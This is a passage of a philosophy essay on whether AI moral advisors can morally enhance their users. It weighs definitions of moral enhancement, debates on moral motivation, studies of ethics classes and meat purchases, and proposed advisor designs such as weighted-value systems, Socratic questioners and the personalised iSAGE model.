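Viktor's case is a problem for Douglas's original definition, on which better motives are sufficient for moral enhancement, but it does not refute the motivation requirement, on which they are only necessary. Douglas can reply that Viktor's motives are no better overall, because his sense of duty now overrides his love for his daughter, which was a good motive. Anyone who agrees with Arpaly that good motives respond to what actually makes actions right will say that Viktor's motives have become worse.

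The reply does not work for a slightly different Viktor. Suppose he believes that only shunning will bring his daughter back to the church, and that she will go to hell if she stays away. His conversations with the advisor leave him loving her more, so he shuns her more strictly. It would be odd to call this a worse motive, and he may be better in one respect. But if moral enhancement is supposed to make someone a better agent overall, better motives are not enough, because they have to come with beliefs that are at least roughly true.

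Procedural enhancement also faces a problem in Viktor's case. Greater consistency alone would make him worse, because his Sunday calls contradict his principles and he would give up the calls. Schaefer and Savulescu discuss this objection under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", using the example of Huckleberry Finn. If Huck had been a better reasoner, he might have dismissed his friendship with Jim as a bias and turned him in. They reply that the other capacities would steer Huck away from that conclusion, because the case for slavery rests on false beliefs about race and a failure to imagine what slaves suffer. They add that resolving a contradiction at least removes a set of beliefs that could not all be true. It would make people less reliable only if they systematically gave up the wrong belief, and Schaefer and Savulescu see no good reason to expect that.

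So an advisor that improved all six capacities might help Viktor. He might look for evidence that shunning brings people back and find none, or understand for the first time what his silence does to his daughter. But empathy may not be enough. Schaefer and Savulescu describe a man who considers homosexuality immoral and thinks that if he were gay, he would deserve the discrimination. They expect empathy to show him the harm others suffer. But he could see the harm and still think it deserved. Similarly, Viktor could sincerely say that he too should be shunned if he left the church.

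Schaefer and Savulescu face a similar difficulty with bias. If bias means relying on considerations that the person regards as irrelevant, then a racist who sincerely believes that race matters is not biased. They could use a less neutral definition, and they point out that such racists are rare in modern societies. That second point is a reasonable answer for selecting jurors or members of an ethics committee, which are among the uses they have in mind. It is less reassuring for software that millions of people consult, because even a small proportion of those users would be many people.

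### A donor learns the facts

Ruth gives £40 a month to a charity for blind people because she cares about them. A chatbot tells her that another charity restores many more people's sight for the same money, so she switches her £40 to that one. This is narrow enhancement, because she has chosen better than she otherwise would have without any change in her motives or character.

Persson and Savulescu would presumably compare the information to the rescuer's spectacles. They would have a good argument that it improved Ruth's donation without making her a better moral agent. If she didn't know about the better charity because she had never bothered to check, she didn't care quite enough about whether her money helped, and the chatbot has not changed that. If she had checked but a website had misled her, there was probably nothing wrong with her as a moral agent in the first place.

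Perhaps, however, Ruth checked conscientiously but judged badly. She assumed that the charity with the lowest office costs did the most good, and she was swayed by the most moving photographs. Over several conversations, the chatbot gets her to ask what each pound achieves, and for whom. The next year she notices the same mistake in an appeal for earthquake victims without the chatbot's help, so her improvement passes the removal test. She doesn't care more about other people than before, but she is much better at helping them. DeGrazia would call this improved insight, and Schaefer and Savulescu would recognise a better grasp of the facts and less bias.

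Defenders of the requirement could say that Ruth has only acquired a skill, like learning to swim. This objection has some force, since an investor comparing companies uses much the same skill. But part of what Ruth learned was to notice people whose suffering doesn't make for striking photographs, which looks more like moral insight than like swimming. DeGrazia counts an inability to keep attending to unpleasant realities, such as starving children, as a moral defect and calls it a failure of insight.

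Douglas might say that this part of the change did involve Ruth's motives, because the photographs had stirred an emotion that interfered with her concern for everyone else. If "motive" covers such patterns of feeling and attention, requiring better motives can allow some of Ruth's progress to count as moral enhancement. It still excludes the rest, such as giving up the mistaken rule about office costs. So better motives do not seem necessary for moral enhancement when someone acquires a lasting ability to judge well, though merely receiving a useful fact is not enough.

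### Which verdicts depend on the definition?

The table shows the result of applying each standard to Viktor, to Ruth and to someone who simply does what a wise advisor recommends. The results are for the first version of Viktor's story, on the assumption that he is wrong to shun his daughter.

| What has to improve | Viktor stops calling | Ruth is told one fact | Ruth learns to compare charities | A user obeys wise advice |
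|---|---|---|---|---|
| The will to do what one thinks right | Yes | No | No | No |
| Motives, taken in sum | Probably not | No | Only in part | No |
| Ways of forming moral views | No | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Both reflection and behaviour | No | Hardly | Yes | No |

Harris sometimes seems to hold the view in the last row. Raus and colleagues quote him as saying that moral enhancement must both make good actions more likely and include an understanding of right and wrong.

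The user who simply obeys is the most important case for AI advisors, since obeying is an easy way to use one. Someone who cares about behaviour or outcomes will say that the advisor has morally enhanced this user, while someone who cares about motives or reflection will deny it. The same disagreement arises between moral theories. Liu and colleagues argue that a Kantian must reject such an advisor, because a person who relies on it to make moral decisions is not governing himself by his own reason. They think a virtue ethicist could accept this reliance at most as an early stage in acquiring good habits. So whether a company can truthfully sell such an advisor as a tool for moral enhancement may depend on which respectable definition of the term is used.

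Whether AI advice counts as moral enhancement also depends on other parts of the definition. Raus and colleagues point out that Douglas and DeGrazia count interventions that people intend or expect to work, even if they fail, whereas Harris counts only those that succeed. If intention is required, a general chatbot that nobody designed or consulted for moral improvement might not count, even if it made its users better. But if only successes count, "moral enhancement makes people better" becomes true by definition, and a developer could dismiss every user the product made worse as not a case of moral enhancement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), the literature normally reserves "enhancement" for biomedical interventions, which would exclude all AI advice, however good.

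Rowlands (2018), in *What is Moral Enhancement?*, concludes that neither moral enhancement nor "being moral" has a clear meaning, because there are so many ways of going wrong morally. That goes too far, because a vague term can still cover specific improvements. A weightlifter and a marathon runner are fit in different ways, but a coach can say which kind of fitness has improved. Researchers who study AI advice can likewise report its effects on motives, moral judgement and behaviour separately. Whether Ruth counts as enhanced would also matter much less if learning how to help people had made her care more about them.

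## Does knowing better make people want to do better?

Ruth might well have come to care more about blind people as she learned how to help them. Proposals for artificial moral advisors depend on something like this happening fairly often. An advisor gives people facts and arguments, which act first on their beliefs, including their beliefs about what they ought to do. Anyone who accepts the motivation requirement needs a reason to think that better motives will follow. The argument could go like this:

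1. An artificial moral advisor can improve a person's moral judgement.
2. When a person's moral judgement improves, her moral motives improve too.
3. An intervention that improves a person's moral motives morally enhances her.
4. So an artificial moral advisor can morally enhance people.

Step 2 is the doubtful one, since step 3 is roughly Douglas's definition and whether AI advice is good enough to improve anyone's judgement is a separate question. Step 2 combines the claim that a new moral judgement brings some motivation to act on it with the claim that this motivation leaves the person with better motives than before. Suppose a chatbot convinces the nurse who gave the double dose that she ought to tell the patient. She may feel some inclination to tell him, but it could be gone by morning, or be only a wish to get rid of an uncomfortable thought.

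### Does a moral judgement always motivate?

Motivational internalists think it does. Bromwich (2013) states their view as the claim that, necessarily, a person who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something will be motivated to do it. The motivation need not be strong. The nurse may sincerely judge that she ought to tell the patient and still say nothing because her fear of losing her job is stronger.

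Motivational externalists think a moral judgement motivates people only when it combines with a separate desire, such as the desire to be a decent person. The philosopher David Brink suggests that if sympathy is a deep and widely shared part of human psychology, most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires, though nothing guarantees it.

One reason to accept internalism is that people's motivation usually changes when their moral views do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates this argument, made by the philosopher Michael Smith, with the example of Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic. After a long discussion, Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. Most people would expect Jones to stop protesting. Smith argues that internalism explains this best, because it holds that being motivated is part of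 making a moral judgement. Artificial moral advisors are supposed to do what Thomson does, so it is encouraging for their supporters that expecting Jones to stop seems so natural.

But internalism helps the argument for enhancement less than one might think. Suppose the nurse tells the chatbot she agrees that she ought to own up, but she feels no inclination to do so. An internalist will conclude that she has not sincerely made the judgement. If internalism is true, genuine moral judgements always motivate, but it is also harder to get someone to make one, so the doubt about step 2 becomes a doubt about step 1.

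This is clearest for noncognitivists, who think that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes rather than beliefs. On their view, an advisor that changed only the nurse's beliefs would not change her moral judgement. To get her to judge that she ought to tell the patient, the advisor would have to make her want to tell him, at least a little.

If externalism is true, the effect of advice depends on what the person already wants. Suppose the nurse wants to do right but suspects that telling the patient would only frighten him. If the chatbot convinces her that he ought to know, her existing wish to do right will now motivate her to tell him. So an externalist can believe that good advice makes well-meaning people act better and still doubt that it improves their motives.

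Some virtue theorists, including John McDowell and Margaret Little, take a view more favourable to advisors. They think that a person who understands her situation fully enough will be moved by it, so someone who isn't moved has failed to understand something. If they are right, the way to help a nurse who doesn't care about her patient is to help her see his situation properly. However, the understanding they have in mind is a whole outlook on how to live, which a single conversation is unlikely to provide.

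### People who know and don't act

An amoralist is someone who makes moral judgements and is completely unmoved by them. Externalists think such people are possible, and Bromwich mentions psychopaths and people with depression as their usual examples. Internalists typically reply that an amoralist only appears to make moral judgements. R. M. Hare described people who use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. An unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence might tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. A chatbot could easily teach someone to make judgements of this kind, since its user could learn which actions other people disapprove of without coming to share their disapproval.

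The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that some people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are real amoralists. They score normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral opinions match other people's, but they often fail to act on those opinions. Their skin also doesn't show the usual response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as evidence that they lack motivation. Her critics reply that these patients may have lost their grasp of moral concepts, or may use moral words only in Hare's sense. If Roskies is right, a person can keep her moral knowledge but lose all motivation to act on it, and better advice would not restore that motivation.

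Few people who consult chatbots are like these patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more ordinary woman, who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she morally ought to. She decides that she has done enough and loses her motivation, but she still thinks she ought to continue. She is neither depressed nor confused about what "ought" means. Some internalists respond with a weaker theory, "deferred internalism", on which her judgement can still count as a moral judgement because related ones, such as those she made in the past, did motivate her. This fits her case, but it also means that a user could sincerely accept a chatbot's advice without being motivated by it at the time. An advisor also couldn't help this woman by teaching her what her duty is, because she already knows.

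Weakness of will is much more common. A weak-willed person judges that she ought to do something but fails to do it because she is tempted or tired. Internalists allow for this. Smith claims only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational, or "good and strong-willed". Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition.

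Smith's qualification also excludes many of the people who most need help. The donor who knows that she should give to charity but spends the money on frivolous things doesn't need better moral judgement. An advisor might still help her, for instance by suggesting that she schedule a donation for the day her salary arrives, but that would improve her behaviour without changing her motives.

### Wanting to do right and caring about the patient

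Smith also argues that externalists misdescribe what motivates good people. When a good person's moral views change, her motivation changes with them, and externalists need a desire that explains this. A desire to protect patients couldn't explain it, because that desire would stay the same if she came to think something else was right. Smith argues that externalists must therefore appeal to a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. But then a good nurse would want to help her patient only because helping him is right. Smith thinks good people care directly about others, and that caring only about doing what is right is "a fetish or moral vice".

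Externalists have several replies. One is that a nurse can want to do right and also care directly about her patient. David Copp adds that she may be disposed to want whatever she judges to be right, without having a general desire to do right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defends the desire to be moral. She thinks it can lead a person who judges that she ought to help someone to want to help him, and that the new desire can then continue independently of the first. A nurse might start sitting with a lonely patient because she thinks she should, and after a month look forward to seeing him.

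These replies seem good enough to save externalism. The word "fetish" is also rather harsh, because people who are unsure what to do can hardly avoid wanting to do right in this general way. Without a desire like that, they would have little reason to ask an advisor what they ought to do.

But Smith's distinction is useful even if his argument fails, because it separates two ways advice might motivate someone. If the chatbot tells the nurse only that she ought to tell the patient, this will motivate her only if she wants to do right, or at least to follow its advice. Suppose instead it points out that the patient's next dose is due at six and that the doctor thinks the patient has had the normal amount. These facts are part of what makes it right to tell him, and the nurse could be moved by them without thinking about morality at all, as Huckleberry Finn was moved by Jim. Even if she already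 knew both facts, drawing her attention to them may be enough to engage her concern.

Wanting to do what is right and caring directly about people are both useful. A nurse who wants to do right will be honest even with a patient she dislikes and might not sympathize with. But if she relies entirely on an advisor to know what is right, bad advice will make her act badly. Someone who also cares directly about the people involved has a reason to question bad advice. Viktor kept phoning his daughter because he loved her, even after his principles implied that he should stop.

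### If the advisor offers no incentive

Liu and colleagues object that an artificial moral advisor gives people no incentive to follow its advice, a point they credit to Lara and his co-author Jan Deckers. People may not feel driven to follow a recommendation even if it is ideal by their own principles, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the advisor may be "largely superfluous". Lara and Deckers raise a similar worry about their own proposal for an advisor. They concede that AI can directly correct only failures of thinking, and they ask what use a more accurate judgement would be to someone with a weak will or strong conflicting emotions.

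Incentives would be an odd solution, since wanting a reward is not a moral motive. If the objection is about moral enhancement, it must be that advice gives people no *moral* motive.

One answer is that people who ask for advice usually have a moral motive already. A nurse who voluntarily and sincerely asks a chatbot what she should do presumably wants to do right, and she needs an answer more than encouragement. This is a good reply to the claim that the advice is superfluous, but it is a poor defence of moral enhancement because it assumes that she had the motive before she asked.

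People also sometimes ask for advice to confirm what they already think. Liu and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who cannot decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother, who lives only for him. If he consults a priest whose views he knows, he has in a sense already chosen the answer. Liu and colleagues expect people to treat artificial advisors similarly, accepting recommendations that suit their existing views and rejecting the others, until the advisor provides only "self-reinforcing cheerleading". For example, a man who wants to skip his sister's wedding may be motivated to follow a chatbot's advice only if it says he can.

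Lara and Deckers answer their own worry by arguing that better thinking can indirectly change what people want. They suggest that good arguments can persuade people, and that virtual reality could give them a more vivid sense of how their choices affect others. The second idea seems more promising. Someone who has known for years that children die of malaria may give nothing until she hears about one particular child. The story strengthens a concern that was weak or dormant, which is closer to moral enhancement than telling her which charity is best.

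This works only if the person already has some concern to strengthen. An indifferent nurse could listen to a detailed description of the patient's night and learn what it was like without wanting to help him. Vividness can also mislead people, as the charities' photographs misled Ruth.

### Evidence from ethics teaching

Whether better judgement usually leads people to act better is partly an empirical question. Teachers were trying to improve people's moral judgement long before researchers began testing AI advice, so the results of moral education are a reasonable place to look.

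Psychologists first looked for correlations between moral reasoning and behaviour. Lawrence Kohlberg had measured the quality of people's moral reasoning by how they justified their answers to dilemmas. Augusto Blasi's review, *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), covered research relating moral reasoning to delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other behaviour. Blasi concluded that the studies overall seemed to support the view that reasoning matters to behaviour, but that this support needed qualifying in each area. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes the correlations he catalogued as consistently small. Kupfersmid and Wonderly reported finding no link in *Moral maturity and behavior* (1980).

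Moral behaviour seems hard to predict from any single measure, including one that should be close to moral motivation. In *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) combined 111 studies of moral identity, which is roughly how central being moral is to a person's sense of who they are. Moral identity had a correlation of 0.22 with moral behaviour, explaining about 5% of the variation between people, and it predicted behaviour no better than other psychological measures did. It is therefore too early to conclude that moral judgement matters less than motivation.

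Ethics professors think about moral questions for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some answers against records of behaviour. *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview of their research, reports that ethicists on average behave indistinguishably from other professors. In the one study that compared attitudes with behaviour on several issues, ethicists were also neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on their stated views.

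Eating meat is the most striking case. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with about 45% of the other philosophers and a fifth of the professors in other departments. But Schwitzgebel and Rust found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how many said they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal. However, *Do ethicists eat less meat* (2009) reports that, on another question in the survey, 25.5% of the ethicists said they never ate the meat of mammals, compared with 19.4% of the other philosophers and 13.7% of the remaining professors. The difference between the ethicists and the non-philosophers was significant.

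In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) regard their survey findings as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The challenge is real, but the surveys compare different people at one time, so they don't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had chosen another field.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and others covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and received a link to an optional film that included footage of factory farms. Schwitzgebel predicted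 that the class would have no detectable effect on what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer predicted that it would have one.

The class changed students' opinions and purchases. About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold meant to exclude snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The effect seemed to last at least several weeks. It came from many students buying slightly less meat, since the researchers could identify only one who appeared to have become a vegetarian.

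Other results were less impressive. The researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with several vegan dishes, but only a third used it, and in each group 10% of those who did chose something vegetarian. The charity class may even have backfired. Its students had read an article by Singer against spending money on luxuries, and they were slightly less inclined than the other students to say they planned to avoid expensive luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much Singer counts as a luxury.

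The same researchers repeated the meat experiment with 730 students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), although they had purchase records for only 113, and compared them with 226 students from outside the classes. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% among students who took the class and barely changed in the comparison group. It fell from 30% to 21% in groups that watched the film and from 30% to 25% in groups that didn't, and the smaller fall was only just statistically significant. Vegetarian teaching assistants had led all the meat discussions in the first experiment, but in the second the fall was similar for students whose assistants ate meat.

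Two studies of environmental arguments also found effects. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and others on 215 economics students, some of whom had a class on meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their purchases containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 72.7% of British students who watched an environmental video chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29.4% of a control group. This effect is much larger, but choosing a meal in a study is easier than changing what one buys all term.

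These experiments are good evidence that advice can work without incentives. The Riverside students had not asked for advice about their diet, and nobody rewarded them for buying less meat. In the first experiment, they didn't know that researchers would look at their purchases, so they weren't trying to impress the researchers.

It is less clear that they bought less meat because their moral judgement had changed. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying less of it was only 0.13. The link was somewhat clearer in the second, where meat was in 35% of the larger purchases by students who thought it unethical, compared with 50% for students who didn't. Some students may already have disapproved of factory farming and taken the class as a prompt to eat differently. Others may have learned from the discussion that vegetarianism was more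 normal among their classmates than they had thought.

Social influence could also explain why students changed when ethics professors seemed not to. One discussion can change what a student thinks her peers do, but an ethicist's colleagues go on eating much as they did before. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggests that ethicists may have made most of their changes when they were students themselves.

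The more serious gap for step 2 is that the researchers measured purchases, not motives. One student might skip the burger because she has started to care about cows, another because the film made her feel sick, and a third because her friends from the class are at the same table. It would help to know whether they also stopped buying leather shoes, since disgust at meat or friends at lunch would give them little reason to do that.

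## What kinds of artificial moral advisor have been proposed?

The students at Riverside all read the same article, whatever they already thought about meat. An artificial moral advisor could instead respond to each person individually. Philosophers have proposed several designs, which differ in what the user supplies, what the system does with it, what it returns, and how much thinking the user still has to do.

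A single case makes the proposed advisors easier to compare. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) imagine an environmentalist who wants to reduce her carbon footprint but is also devoted to her family, who live a flight away. Suppose her name is Marta and her mother turns seventy next month.

### Systems that decide for people

Lara and Deckers call a design "exhaustive" if it leaves moral decisions entirely to a machine. Marta would supply at most the facts of her situation. The designers would choose a moral theory in advance, the system would work out whether she should go, and she would only have to obey. Lara and Deckers imagine that a brain implant might direct her actions, or that a political system might penalise her for disobeying.

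The two works that usually illustrate this category don't fit it very well. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, first presented in 1991, Gips asks how to program a robot to behave ethically. A robot that judged actions by their consequences would need to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict their results and evaluate them. To evaluate the results, it could multiply each person's happiness by a weight and add up the products. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, a utilitarian weights everyone equally, and someone worried about justice might give more weight to people who are badly off. A robot could instead follow rules, such as "don't deceive" and "keep your promise", but it would need a way to settle conflicts between them.

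Gips imagines a government or a philanthropist releasing thousands of these robots to live as moral saints. But he adds that such a robot might "serve best as an advisor to humans", telling them which action would be best and why. This advisory role is much closer to the later proposals than the label "exhaustive" suggests.

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich argues that people should build machines that are morally better than they are, and then bring about human extinction. He argues that evolution has left people with strong preferences for their relatives and their own group, which limit how moral they can become. He thinks machines without that history could fully accept that other beings matter as much as they do. This plan would replace people with something better, so it is not a way of enhancing them.

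People disagree about moral theories, which is an obstacle to any exhaustive system. A utilitarian machine and a rule-following one might give Marta opposite instructions, and if she could choose between them, she would be making part of the decision herself.

### Systems that apply the user's own values

Lara and Deckers call a design "auxiliary" if the user supplies the values, the system works out what they imply, and the user decides whether to act on the result. Savulescu and Maslen proposed an early system of this kind in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*.

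Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes the details of their plan. The user gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list, such as fairness, legality, environmental protection and family relationships. For each option, the system estimates how far it would uphold each value, from 1 (fully upholds it) to −1 (fully compromises it). It then multiplies each score by the value's weight, combines the results for each option, and suggests the best one. The simplest way to combine the results is to add them.

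Suppose Marta gives family a weight of 0.9 and the environment 0.8. With some invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Family score | Environment score | Total | Total if she swaps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the party | 1 | −0.9 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Stay at home and call | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The system advises Marta to fly, but it would have advised her to stay at home if she had swapped the two weights. Few people could say whether their concern for the environment is 0.8 or 0.9. The advice depends just as much on the scores, which the system assigns. One seat on a plane that will take off anyway could count as a serious compromise or a trivial one, depending on how one thinks about small contributions to a large harm. That is partly a moral question, so the designers would supply some of the moral judgement even though Marta chose the values.

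Other parts of the system would monitor users for bias and for bodily states that affect judgement. Before a decision about fairness, it might suggest that the user hide the candidates' genders from herself. It might warn someone with high testosterone and too little sleep that people in that condition tend to give overall benefits too much weight, so his present view may not match his lasting principles. The system would also observe what users do and adjust their weights accordingly, but it could mistake a lapse for a change of mind. If Marta flew somewhere sunny every winter and felt guilty each time, the system might infer she cared less about the environment.

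### The ideal observer and its limits

Giubilini and Savulescu also let the user choose the values, but they modelled their advisor on Firth's ideal observer. Firth used this all-knowing, dispassionate judge to explain what moral statements mean. In his theory, calling an act wrong means saying that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, perhaps with disapproval.

Firth gave his observer all the facts because choosing the relevant ones would already require a view about what matters morally, which is what he was trying to explain. Working software has to be selective, so Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's values determine which facts are relevant. This makes their advisor less ideal than it sounds. It would look up the emissions from Marta's flight because she cares about them. If she had never thought about the people who live under the flight path, her values would not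 lead it to mention them.

Some critics object that a dispassionate observer lacks something essential to morality. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that emotions quickly substitute for difficult calculations and draw people's attention to what matters, and that software could do both with less bias. It could even advise someone that anger is the right response to an injustice. But they concede that it couldn't feel approval on the user's behalf or replace the emotions that move people to act on their judgements.

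Giubilini and Savulescu propose that moral experts set the advisor's fixed limits, such as the ban on advice to kill or steal. Experts could also prepare more specific versions. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what that requires in a particular case could choose an advisor configured by a Catholic expert, without specifying anything else.

Liu and colleagues object that any such limits favour some moral principles over others, and that rules have exceptions. A ban on violence would rule out advice to tackle an armed attacker, and a ban on racial discrimination might conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that killing and stealing are occasionally right, but they think these cases are rare and that the advisor could tell people it doesn't cover them. That answer is sensible for killing but less convincing for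 the minority-owned businesses, because choosing where to shop is the sort of everyday decision the advisor was meant to help with.

### Surprising advice and reflective equilibrium

Giubilini and Savulescu hope that advice that seems wrong to users will help them towards reflective equilibrium. Someone is in reflective equilibrium when her principles fit her judgements about particular cases, after she has revised each in light of the other. The equilibrium is narrow if she has made them fit within one moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or a religion, and wide if she has also weighed that outlook against its rivals.

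Their example is a man who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way. The advisor tells him to give half his income to charity, which seems far too much. He could keep a softer version of his outlook and give a third. Or he could decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt a different view, perhaps one that requires him to help only when the sacrifice isn't too great.

Either change would make his beliefs more coherent and save him a lot of money. He may have found a real flaw in his principle or just an excuse. Reflective equilibrium can't settle which, because it requires only that his beliefs fit together. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a more recent system that uses several language models and is based on a model of reflective equilibrium, so it will probably have the same problem.

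### When the user's values are bad or unstable

Klincewicz thinks advice tied to the user's values will fail the people who most need to improve. He imagines John, a white American who grew up among racists. John sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does nothing. He then gets the advisor that Savulescu and Maslen designed and assigns the maximum weight to fairness and benevolence, because he sincerely believes he cares about both. When he sees the same thing again, the advisor tells him to report the officer. Klincewicz expects John to ignore this advice, because John doesn't think Chinese people count in the same way. If the system responded by lowering his weight for fairness, John would protest.

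Klincewicz admits that the information might help if John's bias were unconscious, but he would prefer a system that argues with a convinced racist. John could ask it whether he should report the officer and get a definite yes, with reasons drawn from a moral theory such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. Klincewicz even hopes that the undue trust people sometimes put in machines might lead John to accept an argument he would reject from another person, though such trust would also make bad arguments more persuasive.

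Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think this criticism is important but easy to overstate. Many people have reasonable values but apply them badly, and they would benefit from being more consistent and better informed. This seems true of Marta, but John's problem is his values. An advisor that accepts its users' values is therefore most useful to people whose values are already fairly good.

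Even users themselves may not be able to say what their values are. Liu and colleagues argue that people work out their priorities afresh in each situation, depending on how it is framed and what they have recently experienced. Marta would therefore never have a moment free of all bias in which to enter her true weights. She might put family first after a phone call with her mother and the environment first after a documentary about glaciers. Values can also change more permanently, for example after someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. A user may act on outdated advice before she notices the change and updates the settings.

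Liu and colleagues consider much of this variation useful because people have to adapt to new situations, and some of it surely is. But Marta would presumably be unhappy to learn that her decision depended on what was on television. An advisor could ask for her weights on several days and show her how much they varied. She would then have reason not to rely on any single answer, though she still wouldn't know which one to trust.

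### An advisor that asks questions

Lara and Deckers object that auxiliary designs leave users too passive. Once users have chosen their values, they only have to accept or reject the advice, and little encourages them to question those values. Lara and Deckers instead propose a Socratic advisor, which questions the answer a user proposes and leaves the final decision to the user. Lara wants the system to be neutral between moral views and to hold people only to standards of good reasoning.

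Landes and colleagues list five functions of this advisor: supplying facts, clarifying concepts, pointing out faulty logic, detecting bias, and advising on how to carry out a decision. Suppose Marta says she should fly because family comes first. The system might tell her that the flight's emissions are higher than she had assumed. It might ask whether "comes first" means before everything or only before her own convenience. It might remind her that she criticised her brother for flying to see his children, or that it is two in the morning and she has just argued with her mother. If she decides not to go, it could help her plan a summer visit by train.

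Lara and Deckers also give sample questions. The system would ask users why they believe something, whether that is their last reason, whether they know a word has other meanings, and whether they realise two of their claims contradict each other. They drew inspiration partly from older teaching software, including a program that presented the case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and periodically asked whether the doctors should do as he wished.

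Landes and colleagues describe later work in which Lara and Rodríguez-López call such interventions "Socratic nudges". An ordinary nudge makes one choice more likely without forbidding the others, as when a cafeteria puts apples where people will see them. A Socratic nudge prompts people to reason, and it succeeds if it increases their "argumentative productivity". By that standard, the advisor could succeed with Marta whichever way she decides, but it might also succeed with John by making him better at defending his indifference.

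A Socratic advisor also can't be completely neutral. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that its emphasis on logic and argument favours theories that moral judgements are beliefs, and leaves too little room for emotion. The advisor also has to choose which claims to question. If it kept asking Marta to justify the flight but never to justify missing the party, she could probably guess that it favoured not flying.

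Lara and Deckers propose that the system tell users when their view departs from common sense, without assuming that common sense is right. This might make John or Viktor reconsider. But in the American South of 1850, it would also have told an abolitionist that hardly any of her neighbours agreed with her.

### A model of the user

According to Giubilini and colleagues, earlier designs wrongly assume that values are static or that people can discover them by introspection. They think people also learn what they value by observing their own behaviour, and that friends sometimes notice patterns that the person has missed. They propose iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"), a hypothetical language model that developers would fine-tune, or train further, on one person's record.

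Marta would choose the material, which might include her written reflections, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas and records of her behaviour. The model could run on her own computer to protect her privacy. It would infer her values from the material and advise her as a "digital ethical twin". Its reply might show that she always describes herself as an environmentalist first, but that she has never missed a family birthday and the only flights she has regretted were for holidays. She would then have to decide whether to go, and whether she wanted to keep the values the model had inferred.

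Giubilini and colleagues answer the objection about shifting values in the same way. Because iSAGE would use present as well as past data, it could detect a gradual change before Marta noticed it herself, which would be an advantage over a list of weights. They admit it is uncertain whether language models can do this well, but they cite encouraging evidence. In one study, models judged people's preferences from descriptions of them with over 80% accuracy when the models were highly confident.

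Predicting what people prefer is easier than finding out what they value. A gambler's bank statements show that he bets every Friday, but not that he wishes he could stop. His diary might show that, which is a good reason to include several kinds of evidence. Viktor's record would contain his Sunday phone calls as well as his statements about shunning, and a model trained on it might show him that he values his daughter more than his declared principles suggest. An advisor trained on John's record, though, would probably reproduce his prejudices.

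A model of someone's past self might also keep her from changing. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Leuenberger that personalised advisors may leave less room for moral development, because they extrapolate conservatively from what the user already believes. Leuenberger would prefer a general advisor that exposes people to competing views.

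New data only partly solves this problem. If a man has eaten meat for thirty years, his first doubts about it will be a tiny part of his record, and the model may treat them as temporary. If he then follows its advice and eats meat, that becomes further evidence that he is happy to do so. Developers could give recent entries more weight, and Giubilini and colleagues want iSAGE to help people reflect on who they would like to become. But iSAGE would work mainly from ideals the user has already expressed, and some of the best moral changes begin with someone else's idea.

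### Several mentors, and the problem of checking them

Volkman and Gabriels observe that people already improve morally largely by reading, talking and arguing with one another, and they want AI to take part in that discussion. They propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, such as Stoicism, Buddhism or Aristotelian ethics. They compare a mentor to an interactive book.

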